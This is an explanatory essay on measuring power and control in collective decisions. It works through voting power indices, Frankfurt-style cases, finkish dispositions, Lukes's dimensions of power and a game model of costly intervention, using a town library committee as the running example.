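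This argument requires that Ann could like z best. The theorem therefore assumes that preferences are *top-rich*, meaning that for every outcome that matters separately to an agent, at least one of her possible preferences ranks it above all the others. Without this assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose a town will build a library, a pool or a rubbish dump, and Ann could like either the library or the pool best but would always rank the dump last. One mechanism builds the library or the pool, whichever Ann prefers, and another always builds the dump. If nobody else minds what gets built, the first mechanism Pareto-dominates the second. But the first doesn't give Ann more freedom in the required sense, because its menu for her doesn't include the dump.

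The theorem also leaves many pairs of rules unranked. Moving from Ann's dictatorship to majority rule gives Ben and Cleo larger menus but Ann smaller ones, so neither rule dominates the other. Basteck and Lojkine point out that even a dictatorship counts as maximising freedom, because no other mechanism gives some agents larger menus without shrinking the dictator's.

To compare people under the same rule, they count the items in each person's menu. For dividing offices, they study rules that are efficient (no other allocation would be better for someone and worse for nobody) and that no group can profitably manipulate. If all preferences are equally likely and independent, the average menu under any such rule contains (n + 1)/2 of the n offices. For example, when three colleagues choose in order, their menus contain three, two and one offices, so the average is two. Choosing a different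 rule of this kind can shift freedom from one person to another but can't increase the average menu size.

One alternative to a fixed order is *top trading cycles*. Each person starts with one office and points to the owner of the office she likes best. Whenever the pointing forms a circle, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest continue with the remaining offices. Everyone can choose freely among all the offices if the others have certain preferences, but one person can sometimes determine which of all the offices another gets. Under serial dictatorship, nobody can move another person between more than two offices, but the order determines in advance who has more freedom. Basteck and Lojkine prove that with four or more people, no rule of this kind can both offer everyone the possibility of a full choice and limit power over others to two offices.

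### The chance of being pivotal

In a vote between two options, a voter is *pivotal* if changing her vote would change the result, given how the others vote. Her menu contains both options if she is pivotal and only one if she isn't. When we don't know what the others want, we can ask how likely she is to be pivotal. The two best-known measures of voting power give this probability under different assumptions.

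A voter's *Banzhaf index* is the proportion of all combinations of the others' votes in which she is pivotal. This equals her probability of being pivotal if each of the others votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Lionel Penrose introduced the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf proposed it again in 1965. If the voters join a coalition one by one, a voter's *Shapley-Shubik index* is the proportion of all possible orders in which her arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced this index in 1954.

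Suppose Ella has two votes in a company, Finn and Gus have one each, and a proposal needs three of the four votes. Finn and Gus can vote in four combinations. Ella is pivotal in three of them, because the proposal needs her votes and at least one of theirs, so her Banzhaf index is 3/4. Finn is pivotal in only one of the four combinations of Ella's and Gus's votes, when Ella votes yes and Gus votes no, so his index is 1/4. Gus's index is also 1/4, for the same reason.

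The three can join in six orders. Ella comes first in two of them, and the second to join then completes the majority, which is Finn in one order and Gus in the other. In the other four orders, Ella completes it, whether she comes second or third. The Shapley-Shubik indices are therefore 2/3 for Ella and 1/6 each for Finn and Gus.

| Shareholder | Votes | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
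| Ella | 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Finn | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Gus | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Philip Straffin showed that the Shapley-Shubik index is also a probability of being pivotal. To calculate it, we draw a number p at random between 0 and 1, then let each of the others vote yes with probability p. Ella is pivotal unless both the others vote no, so her probability is 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3 over all values of p. Finn's is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6. Because everyone shares the same p, voters agree more often than they would with fair coins, which reduces each library committee member's chance of being pivotal from 1/2 to 1/3.

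In a vote between two options, the average number of items in a voter's menu is 1 plus her probability of being pivotal. With fair coins, Ella's average is 1.75 and Finn's is 1.25.

Napel and Widgrén also cite a 1969 result of Douglas Rae's, which implies that when everyone votes by fair coin toss, a voter succeeds with probability 1/2 plus half her Banzhaf index. This agrees with the earlier figures for Ann, whose index on the committee is 1/2. Barry's measure of her decisiveness is half that index. The relationship between success and the index holds only because the coin tosses are independent. If Finn always agreed with Ella, for example, he would succeed every time.

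### Does power belong to the rules?

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover distinguish *a priori* power, which comes only from the decision rule, from *actual* power, which also depends on things like diplomacy, political pressure and what the members want. They think actual power is too complicated to analyse in practice, especially when the aim is to judge whether a rule is fair. Their deeper objection, which Basteck and Lojkine quote, is that if we take all the actual forces into account, we may be measuring only who does get what, rather than who can get it.

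Braham's argument that abilities do not change with preferences comes from a chapter written with Manfred Holler, and it concerns only a player's own preferences. They criticise a way of analysing games like the one between Ella, Finn and Gus. Suppose that Ella will share the profits of a decision with whichever of the other two supports her, and that Finn and Gus have no credible way to join forces against her. She can offer Finn almost nothing and threaten to go to Gus instead. Finn will accept, because he would otherwise get nothing. Napel and Widgrén concluded from this that Finn and Gus are more or less powerless, even though the indices assign them power.

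Braham and Holler reply that this confuses being unwilling with being unable. Robinson Crusoe has a recording of a Wagner opera on his laptop. He hates Wagner and will never play the recording, but he is able to. Finn can likewise refuse Ella's offer, although he never will. Denying this, they say, confuses having a power with exercising it. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the United States Congress has the power to override vetoes even under a president who never vetoes anything.

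The argument counts against measuring sensitivity at a player's present preferences. By that measure, with Ben at 0.3 and Cleo at 0.7, Ann has full power over the book budget if she wants to spend 0.5 and none if she wants to spend 0.1. It would be strange if she lost her power by wanting to spend less. Menus don't have this problem, since Ann's menu is the same in both cases. Basteck and Lojkine accept that an agent's power can't depend on her own preferences. They vary those preferences and hold only other people's fixed. Braham and Holler expressly leave aside the role of other people's preferences.

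Basteck and Lojkine answer Felsenthal and Machover the same way. A menu lists what an agent would get under each of her possible preferences, including ones she doesn't have, so it still describes who can get what. This reading seems contestable to me only where the mechanism can be manipulated.

 

We still can't work out Ann's menu without knowing what Ben and Cleo want. A priori power indices avoid this problem only by replacing the others' real preferences with an assumption, such as that each voter flips a fair coin. That assumption is reasonable if we know nothing about the voters, but it understates Ann's power if we know that Ben and Cleo disagree about everything, since she then decides every vote.

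The two kinds of measure are easy to combine. Basteck and Lojkine recover the a priori indices by averaging over menus, and Napel and Widgrén define a priori power as the average of power in particular situations. Napel and Widgrén also think that each kind has its use. To find fair voting weights for the Council of the European Union, we should ignore what the governments currently want. If all citizens are to have the same indirect chance of deciding the result, Penrose's measure then implies that each country's index should be proportional to the square root of its population. But an a priori index would have been little help to Margaret Thatcher when she negotiated the Single European Act, because she needed to know what the other governments would accept.

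Some of the disagreement is about words. *Power and Luck* describes a variant of Barry's account in which Keith Dowding varies the other actors' preferences as well. An actor's decisiveness then changes with what the others want, but his power doesn't. When Ann and Ben disagree, for example, Cleo becomes decisive but not more powerful. Whichever word we use, who controls the vote on the library depends on what Ann and Ben actually want, not on an average over everything they might have wanted.

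### Which preferences to try

To apply the preference test, we must also decide which alternative preferences to consider. Basteck and Lojkine allow every preference in a given set, and the larger the set, the larger the menus can be. They contrast this with Görlach and Motz's 2024 power index, where each player's alternatives are the other players' preferences. To measure Ann's power by their index, we would ask what would happen if she wanted what Ben wants, or what Cleo wants.

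This method has the advantage of using only preferences that somebody holds. But suppose Ann is a dictator and all three members want the library. Replacing her preferences with Ben's or Cleo's changes nothing, so the index assigns her no power, even though her menu contains both results. Basteck and Lojkine add that the method can't measure power when there is only one agent, so it can't treat an individual's free choice as a special case of power. Görlach and Motz also measure each change by its effect on the agent's actual utility, so their index depends on how strongly she cares about the outcomes as well as how she ranks them.

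An agent may be unable to have some preferences. Braham and Holler imagine a Robinson whose phobia of Wagner is so severe that he can't want to listen to Wagner's music. They say we should remove the option of listening from the game form, because he isn't free to choose it. In the preference test, we would instead remove the preference for listening from the set. Either way, this Robinson has less power than one who merely finds Wagner boring.

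Itai Sher argued in 2025 that measures based on being pivotal overstate voters' freedom of choice when there are more than two options and the voting rule is manipulable, meaning that voters can gain by misrepresenting what they want. For example, the committee might have to decide whether a site should remain a car park or become a library or a pool. Each member votes for one option, and the site remains a car park if there is a tie. Ben votes for the car park and Cleo for the pool. Ann likes the library best, then the pool, then the car park.

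Ann is pivotal, because voting for the pool would produce a pool and any other vote would leave the car park. But if she votes for the library, her first choice, she gets the car park, her last. To make use of her position, she has to guess how the others will vote. Under a strategy-proof rule, she would get the best outcome in her menu by voting honestly.

Basteck and Lojkine avoid the problem by leaving manipulable rules out of their theory, which is a serious restriction. By Gibbard's theorem, when there are three or more possible outcomes and voters may have any preferences, the only rules left are dictatorships. Other strategy-proof rules exist in special cases, such as votes between two options, choices along a line where everyone prefers options closer to her ideal, and divisions of goods in which people care only about their own share. In most other settings, changing one agent's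 preferences may lead the others to behave differently, as the agenda setter did. Basteck and Lojkine hope to see their approach extended to include such reactions. If the game has several equilibria, the extended test will also need an assumption about which one the players would reach.

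## Cases where the preference test gives the wrong answer

The preference test can give the wrong answer even when we know what everyone wants and how they would all behave. Sometimes nobody passes it, although the decision clearly depended on what people wanted. Sometimes the person who passes it is only a bystander. A group can also pass it when someone else chose what its members would want.

### Unanimous votes

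Suppose Hana and Ivo join the library committee, all five members want the library, and the proposal passes five to none. If Ann had wanted the opposite, it would still have passed four to one, and the same is true of each of her colleagues. Basteck and Lojkine point out that people who all agree in a majority vote get what they want, but none of them could have changed the result alone. No member therefore passes the preference test. But it would be wrong to conclude that the town would have built the library whatever the five of them wanted.

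The test can give the wrong answer because it changes only one preference at a time. It relies on the assumption that if people's wishes settle an outcome, there must be at least one person whose change of mind alone would change it. Lawyers rely on a similar assumption in the *but-for test*, under which A caused B only if B would not have happened without A. The assumption fails when an outcome has more than enough support, which philosophers call *overdetermination*.

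We can repair the test by changing several preferences at once, as in the earlier example of the white majority. If any three of the five members had wanted the opposite, the library would have lost by three votes to two, so each of the ten possible trios passes the test. The group of Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dora also passes, although Dora has no vote. To exclude her, we should count only minimal groups, as with decisive coalitions.

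The result also depends on which agents we group together. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use *responsibility gap* for cases where a group's choices break a rule but no single agent could have prevented it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example with three factories whose decisions can kill the fish in nearby lakes. Putting two factories under one company gives it options that neither factory had alone, but there are still some harmful outcomes that no company could have avoided. Under a different division of the factories, one company could always have saved the fish.

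In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) look instead at which actions were enough to produce the outcome. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Two could have managed it but one could not, so nobody's help was either necessary or sufficient. Under the *NESS test*, which comes from legal theory, an action contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of actions that people actually performed. Any two walkers form a sufficient set that needs both of them, so all three contributed to the rescue. Likewise, any three yes votes were enough for the library, so all five members contributed.

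Braham and van Hees also measure how much each person contributed. Suppose one member of a five-person committee can pass a proposal alone, any three of the other four can also pass it, and all five vote for it. If we count only minimal sufficient sets, the powerful member belongs to one and each of the others belongs to three, so she gets 1/13 of the total and they get 3/13 each, although she can do alone what takes three of them. Braham and van Hees therefore credit a person with every sufficient set that would stop being sufficient without that person's vote, even if it contains superfluous votes. The powerful member has eleven such sets and each of the others has three, so she gets 11/23 and they get 3/23 each.

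But an agent can contribute to an outcome without controlling it. In another of their examples, one firm dumps two litres of a toxin in a river and a second firm dumps half a litre. One litre is enough to kill all the fish. Half a litre from each firm would have been a sufficient set, so the second firm contributed, and its share is 1/5. But it could neither have killed the fish alone nor saved them. Braham and van Hees accept this result, which is reasonable if we want to know who helped to kill the fish. The second firm's share should be zero, though, in a measure of control over whether the fish died.

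Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* uses *contingencies*, which are suppositions about other facts. If Hana and Ivo had voted against the library, Ann's vote would have decided the result, and this is enough to make her vote a cause of the library's approval. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses this idea to define a *degree of responsibility* as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action. In a vote of eleven to none, each voter's degree is 1/6, and in a vote of six to five, each of the six winners has a degree of 1.

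The table applies these ideas to the five committee members, who all vote yes, under different rules for passing a proposal.

| Votes needed to pass | Members who must change to defeat it | Members whose votes are enough to pass it | Each member's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Joint testing finds the groups in the second column, and the NESS test finds those in the third. The two kinds of group are the same size only under simple majority rule, because blocking a proposal usually takes a different number of people than passing it.

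A test that allows contingencies can overstate an agent's control. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an election in which A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, a switch to C by one of B's voters would have tied A and C at nine votes each. Under the earlier versions of the definition, B's voters therefore helped to cause A's victory. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a voter with 1,000 votes, which he can split between two candidates, and another voter with a single vote. If both support the winner, the second voter's vote would be decisive if the first voter split his votes equally. The second voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, which is useless as a measure of his control.

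Under Halpern's modified definition of 2015, we may hold other facts as they actually were, even if the change we are considering would have altered them, but we may not give them new values. *What caused what?* (2017) explains that causes then correspond to the minimal sets of variables whose alteration would change the outcome. In the committee, each minimal set contains the votes of one of the ten trios, so Ann's vote is only part of a cause. Halpern's definition therefore agrees with the joint version of the preference test about the committee.

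*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects to Halpern's modified definition with the case of a gang leader and a follower who does whatever the leader does. Either man's action is enough to kill the victim, but under this definition only the leader causes the death. This is hard to accept if we want to hold the follower responsible. It is right about control, though, because the victim would have lived if the leader had wanted it, and the follower's wishes alone would have changed nothing.

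Testing minimal groups is therefore a better way to judge control than counting contributions. We have to give up asking which member controls a unanimous decision, but that seems a minor loss. Ann shares in the control that several trios have, but she has no control of her own.

### Silent backups

People can also fail the preference test because someone else is waiting to step in. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagines that Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones do what he wants, for example by threatening him or interfering directly with his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black,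 although he could not have done otherwise.

In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) moves the story to a voting booth, where Jones is choosing between Gore and Bush. Black, a neurosurgeon working with the Democrats, has put a device in Jones's brain. If it detects the pattern that comes before a decision to vote for Bush, it will make Jones choose Gore instead. Jones thinks it over and votes for Gore without the device intervening.

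Jones fails the preference test, because his vote would have gone to Gore whatever he wanted. Black passes it, provided that he could have set the device for Bush instead. The man who thought about the choice and made it has no control, and the man who did nothing has all of it. (If the device could only ever produce votes for Gore, neither man would pass alone. Had Black wanted a vote for Bush, he would have needed Jones to want one too.)

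This happens because the test is based only on results. Using it means assuming that the process that produced the decision would also have operated if the agent had wanted something else. In Jones's case, a different process would have taken over.

Fischer, partly in work with the philosopher Mark Ravizza, deals with such cases by distinguishing two kinds of control. People have *regulative control* over an action if they could really have done something else. They have *guidance control* if the action comes from their own process of deliberation and that process responds to reasons. To test for guidance control, we keep the process that actually operated and vary the reasons. Jones's own deliberation would have led him to vote for Bush if he had seen strong enough reasons to, so he has guidance control but not regulative control. Before he divided control in this way, Fischer argued in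 *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility need not require control at all.

Halpern's modified definition counts Jones's decision as a cause by a similar step. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw fails the but-for test, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the device stayed inactive and change Jones's decision, Gore loses the vote.

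Supposing that Black's device would have done nothing is a good way to find out who produced a decision. It is unreliable for finding out who could have changed the decision, because Black built the device to act in that situation. By the same reasoning, a prisoner who likes his cell and never tries the locked door controls whether he stays there, because he would leave if he wanted to and the lock were broken.

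Neil Levy argues in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* that we have no principled reason to ignore silent interveners. One of his cases is a swimmer whose fear of deep water would stop her from saving a drowning child. Unknown to her, a neurosurgeon is ready to suppress the fear if she decides to try. She seems able to save the child because of the neurosurgeon, who has not yet done anything. If a silent helper can give her an ability, a silent opponent should be able to take one away from Jones. *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* replies that Frankfurt's argument can survive this, because his examples can be used in another way that does not depend on Jones keeping his abilities. That reply may show that Jones is still responsible, but it does not show that he has any say over which candidate gets his vote.

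Other philosophers have looked for alternatives that Jones still has. He could at least have shown a different brain pattern, which Fischer calls a "flicker of freedom". Keith Wyma recalls learning to ride a bicycle while his father ran beside him, arms around him but not holding him up. Wyma could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled enough for his father to steady him, and he argues that this made the ride his own achievement. Fischer answers that Jones would show the other pattern involuntarily, and that the device would then produce a vote for which Jones was not responsible. Fischer does not see how adding such a possibility could make Jones responsible if he was not already.

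The flicker does not give Jones control either. Suppose we count a vote he casts unaided as a different outcome from one the device produces. His wishes then make a difference, because wanting to vote for Bush would trigger the device to produce a vote for Gore. He would hardly welcome that, so he influences which of these outcomes occurs but does not control it.

Jones and Black therefore both have a kind of control. Jones guides the vote, and Black has the final say over which candidate gets it. Control can be split this way without brain surgery. In an example from Braham and van Hees, a junior officer gives soldiers an order that leads to the wrongful execution of a prisoner of war. A senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, remains silent. Braham and van Hees count the order and the silence as equal contributions on their measure, but they think the senior officer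 is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to prevent the execution.

### Power that depends on wanting the right thing

Joel is the town's planning officer, and nobody can build the library unless the planning officer signs the permit. Joel wants the library, so he signs. The mayor wants it too, and if Joel opposed it, the mayor would dismiss him and appoint somebody who would sign. The town would therefore get its library whatever Joel wanted, so he fails the preference test. Yet he still had the authority to refuse when he signed.

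We meant to change only what Joel wants, but the change also makes him lose his job. The test gives the wrong answer because it depends on an agent's powers staying the same while we vary his preferences.

Philosophers have met the same problem in the study of *dispositions*, such as fragility. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) credits C. B. Martin with refuting the obvious analysis, that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A disposition is *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and would instantly cast a spell to make it tough if anything struck it. The glass is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line, so it must be fragile too, but it would not break if struck.

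Abilities raise the same difficulty. On a simple analysis, people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. Kittle (2015) discusses Randolph Clarke's example of a strong man who has the power to lift heavy objects but would lose his strength on touching one, and so would fail if he tried. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, describes how Michael Fara, Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin revived the project of the older conditional analyses by treating abilities as dispositions, which makes it important to handle finkish dispositions correctly.

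Lewis's solution is to hold fixed whatever makes the glass fragile. On his analysis, roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if something struck the glass and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. We can likewise hold Joel's job fixed. If he had opposed the library and kept his job until the decision, he would have stopped the library, so he passes the repaired test.

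The analogy isn't perfect, because Lewis allows only intrinsic properties, which don't depend on a thing's surroundings. His example is Willie, a weak pacifist who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. Joel's authority also depends on other people, since it consists in what builders, courts and the mayor would do. If we count such facts, we have to decide which of them to hold fixed. Without any limit, even the mayor's driver could stop the library if he wanted to and everybody let him.

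We can sensibly limit the powers we hold fixed to those that a person's position already includes. Joel then has the power to refuse the permit and the driver does not. But Joel would lose this power whenever he wanted to use it, so it is not much use to him. He has the authority to stop the library but doesn't control whether the town builds it, just as the sorcerer's glass is fragile but nobody can break it by hitting it. The original test was right about his control, and it goes wrong only if we take it to measure the authority of his office.

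Whether Joel passes the preference test depends largely on how fast the mayor can act. Lewis notes that a disposition may take time to produce its effect, so something can interrupt the process after it has begun. If Joel needs a week to issue a refusal and the mayor can dismiss him in a day, the refusal never takes effect. If Joel can refuse on the spot, or can hide his change of mind, he stops the library. He therefore passes the test if we change his preference a minute before he signs, but may fail if we change it a month before. Changing preferences shortly before the decision made sense in the case of Nixon and the Chief Justice, but doing so with Joel would hide the mayor's power over him.

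The preference test can also wrongly credit someone with authority. Suppose that the mayor opposes the library and would give Dora a seat with a veto if she came to oppose it too. Dora now has no vote and likes the library, and the committee approves it. If she disliked it, she would get the seat and block it. The result follows her wishes either way, so she passes the preference test without having any authority. Lewis gives the parallel case of a glass that is not fragile but, if struck, would become fragile soon enough to break. If we hold Dora's present position fixed, she fails the test, which seems right.

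### Wishes that somebody else has produced

In a hypothetical town, voters decide every building project by referendum, and the majority always gets what it wants. The owner of the only newspaper decides what the voters will want. This year he prefers a library to a pool, so he runs stories about illiteracy and drowning, and the voters choose the library. If they had wanted the pool, they would have got it. A large enough group of voters therefore passes the preference test, but the owner seems to control the decision.

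In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is winning open conflicts, the second is keeping issues off the agenda, and the third is shaping people's wishes so that no conflict arises. Lukes argued that the third is the most effective use of power. The preference test misses it because, to avoid backtracking, we change preferences without changing their causes, so the test doesn't detect the owner's influence on those preferences.

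The preference test gives the right answer for some suspicious preferences. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), studied *adaptive preferences*, which people form by giving up wishes they cannot satisfy, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a town never lets its poorest residents vote, and they come to want whatever they are given. Like Dora in the original example, they are always successful but have no control, and the test correctly shows this. The newspaper's readers are different because the outcome does follow their wishes.

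The easiest fix is to apply the test to the owner as well. If he had preferred the pool, he would have run different stories, the voters would have wanted the pool, and the town would have built it. So he passes the test, as the voters do. We can then ask what he would do if the voters changed their minds for reasons of their own. If he would change their minds back before the vote, he resembles Black, and they do not control the result. If he would fail or give up, he is only one of the causes of what they want.

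This counts fewer people as having control than it first seems to. Teachers, doctors and friends also change what we want, but most of them could not make us want just anything. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking may have no way to persuade her to start again. The doctor's menu is narrow because the patient responds to reasons, and the reasons mostly favor quitting. The owner's menu is wide if his readers will believe whatever he prints. An advocate who could persuade an audience of either side of a question falls somewhere in between, and it does not seem wrong to attribute some control to her.

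Other repairs look at how people came to have their preferences. *Responsibility Control Omissions* (Fischer 1997) lists certain kinds of brainwashing, hypnosis and subliminal advertising among the things that we tend to think remove responsibility. Guidance control also requires that the process behind a decision be the agent's own. But it is not clear how to distinguish upbringing from indoctrination, since nobody chooses the influences that first shape their wishes. John Christman (1991) suggested asking whether people would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it. Readers who learned how the owner picked his stories might well be angry. But a thorough indoctrination could teach people to approve of the indoctrination itself, and their preferences would then pass Christman's test.

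Lukes relied on people's *real interests*, which he connected with what they would want if they could choose free of the other party's power. Using these in the preference test would change the verdict on the town. If the voters would have preferred the pool without the newspaper's influence, the outcome does not follow their real interests. But it is hard to find out what people would have wanted. Anybody who claims to know can dismiss what people actually say, and a government could use the same argument to ignore an election.

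Observers can also easily see manufactured consent where there is none. Elster objected that rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation without having produced it, and he doubted that rulers could often create such attitudes on purpose. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that subordinate people often only pretend to agree and speak differently among themselves. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that some deprived women who accept unfair arrangements are making the best bargain available and would choose differently if they had better options.

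These cases can be hard to tell apart, as in one of Lukes's main examples, which comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities. Crenson found that Gary, Indiana, a steel town, acted against pollution much later than neighbouring East Chicago. He attributed the delay partly to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which had hardly needed to say anything. The company's influence may have kept the people of Gary from caring about clean air, in which case we need to test its control over their wishes. Or they may have wanted clean air but thought it pointless or risky to ask, in which case the ordinary preference test would detect that their wishes had no effect.

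## Control when intervening is costly

An agent often has to give something up to use her control, as when Cleo had to cut short a holiday to cast the deciding vote. To say whether someone in her position controls a decision, we have to specify how much she may care about the outcome and how much she may have to give up to intervene.

### What power costs

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed measuring A's power over B by how far A can change what B does. The economist Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, objected that such measures count only the effects of power and leave out two costs. In his terms, the *cost* of A's power is what A gives up to acquire or use it, and the *strength* of that power is what B would lose by refusing to comply.

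Suppose two mayors can each get their town's planning officer to withhold a building permit. The first only has to telephone the officer, while the second would have to spend a month persuading the council to back her. The second mayor's power takes more time and effort to use, though the effect is the same. If the first mayor's officer would lose his job for refusing, while the second's would only miss a bonus, the first mayor's power is also stronger. When each side can put pressure on the other, Harsanyi uses a different measure of strength, taken from game theory.

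Cost is also a problem for Goldman's definition of power, which depends on what a person would get if she wanted it. *Power, time, and cost* mentions that Braybrooke also criticised Goldman over the relation between power and cost. People want many things without being willing to bear the cost of getting them. If wanting an outcome means wanting it whatever the cost, people have power over everything they could ruin themselves to achieve. If it means wanting it only mildly, even a small inconvenience removes their power over it.

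### One person who can intervene

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, formalize the problem as a game between two agents, A and B. B decides whether to do something. Before that, A decides whether to *intervene*, which means taking an action that makes B's act impossible or changes its consequences for B. A threat counts as intervening, even if it is a bluff, because it changes what B expects.

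Let A be the mayor and B be Joel, the planning officer, who wants to sign the permit for the library. The mayor can threaten to dismiss him if he signs. The number v measures how much she values his not signing, and it is negative if she would rather he signed. She loses c by making the threat, perhaps because the threat will annoy the council, and c is always positive. The last two columns of the table give the payoffs of two possible mayors when c = 3.

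| What happens | Joel's payoff | Mayor's payoff | If v = 2 | If v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, Joel signs | 0 | −c | −3 | −3 |
| Threat, Joel doesn't sign | 1 | v − c | −1 | 2 |
| No threat, Joel signs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No threat, Joel doesn't sign | 1 | v | 2 | 5 |

We solve the game by starting with Joel, who moves last. After a threat, he gets 0 by signing and 1 by not signing, so he doesn't sign. Without a threat, he gets 2 by signing and 1 by not signing, so he signs. The mayor can foresee both reactions. She is therefore choosing between v − c, if she makes the threat, and 0, if she doesn't. She intervenes when v is greater than c and leaves Joel alone when v is less than c. (When they are equal, she has no reason to prefer either.)

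With c = 3, a mayor with v = 2 would lose 1 by making the threat, so she leaves Joel alone, although she would prefer that he not sign. A mayor with v = 5 would gain 2, so she makes the threat. The permit decision goes against the mayor's wishes only when v is between 0 and 3, and a higher c would widen that range.

Whether she lacks control in that range depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we look only at the permit, the mayor with a v of 2 doesn't get what she wants. If we include the cost to her, her only options are a signed permit at no cost and a blocked permit at a cost of 3, and she always gets the one she prefers.

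Harsanyi's idea of strength applies to Joel's payoffs. The threat lowers the value of signing from 2 to 0. Signing is worth only 1 more to him than not signing, so any threat that took away more than 1 would work, and a weaker one would fail. Ingham and Lovett discuss an employer who threatens to fire an employee unless she dresses in a certain way. In a perfectly competitive labour market, she would leave for an equally good job, so the employer would gain nothing by the threat and wouldn't make it. In real labour markets, many employees can't leave so easily, so the same threat is much stronger.

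### Changing the person and not the situation

To test the mayor's control, we vary v and keep c fixed. Ingham and Lovett stress that v describes A's psychology (A's goals and the trade-offs A is willing to make), not A's external circumstances. The arithmetic alone doesn't show why this distinction matters, because a mayor with v = 2 and c = 0 would gain 2 from making the threat, the same as a mayor with v = 5 and c = 3.

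But if we varied circumstances too, laws would never limit anybody's control. A law against kidnapping works largely by threatening kidnappers with punishment. If we supposed that there was no punishment, a would-be kidnapper would appear to have as much control over his neighbours as he would in a country without police.

Similarly, suppose a developer offers the mayor a bribe, worth 4 to her, for blocking the library. She cares no more about the library than before, so her v is still 2. With a cost of 3, she now gains 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 by threatening Joel. The bribe shows that the developer may have some control over the permit, but it is no evidence about what the mayor could have done without the developer.

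How hard it is to intervene depends largely on what other people will do. Ingham and Lovett point out that a slave owner depends on the foreman who carries out his instructions, and on the courts and officers who enforce property rights in human beings. If they all stopped cooperating, he would find it far harder to keep a slave from walking away. To test his control, we keep these people's behaviour as it is and change only what he wants.

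### If A cares enough

Ingham and Lovett say that A has the ability to frustrate B's choice if two conditions hold:

- B will not do the act if A intervenes, even if B would otherwise prefer to do it.
- A will intervene if A prefers that B not do the act and cares enough.

This ability runs in only one direction, like a veto, since A can stop B from acting but may not be able to make B act. A single agent who can intervene will nearly always meet the second condition. Ingham and Lovett's exception is somebody so afraid of confrontation that she would fail to act however much was at stake. (Where an intervention needs two people, each may hold back because she expects the other to, and an agent who can still intervene later may prefer to wait.)

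The words "cares enough" cause a difficulty because v can be any number, so however large c is, some possible type of A has a v greater than c. Ingham and Lovett imagine two friends who share a house. One of them could hold the other captive, but he would get a long prison sentence. One of his possible types wants to do this enough to accept the sentence. If that type counts, he controls whether his friend leaves the house, and most of us have the same control over our neighbours.

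If we instead counted only the preferences that A actually has, a slave owner who wishes his slaves well would control nothing they do, because he has no wish to stop them. Ingham and Lovett are defending *republicanism*, the view that people are unfree if somebody else has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if he never uses it. The seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". The preference test supports Sidney's claim, because the slave would have to stay at home if the master wanted it.

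### Types that people can ignore

Ingham and Lovett look for a limit between these extremes. They call a set of A's possible types *ignorable* if nobody's behaviour would change significantly if it became common knowledge that A's type is not in the set. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late, although each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one of them says it openly, it becomes common knowledge.

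Ingham and Lovett consider A's ability sufficiently constrained if only ignorable types of A would intervene. If other types would also intervene, A *dominates* B.

In the example of the two friends who share a house, everybody already behaves as if neither would go to prison to keep the other indoors. Announcing that neither would do so would change nothing, so the types who would do it are ignorable, and the law is a sufficient constraint. The law protects travellers in the same way. Without it, ordinary people might rob them for money, but with it, only hardened criminals would.

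The master's case is different because intervening takes him so little effort. To stop his slave, he has to get out of his chair, walk across the lawn in the hot sun and give his foreman an instruction. He may not care enough to do that, but the slave can't be sure, so she has reason to flatter him or plead with him in the hope of making him indifferent or indulgent. If it were common knowledge that he wouldn't take the trouble, she would not have this reason. The types of master who would take the trouble are therefore not ignorable, and he dominates her however kind he is.

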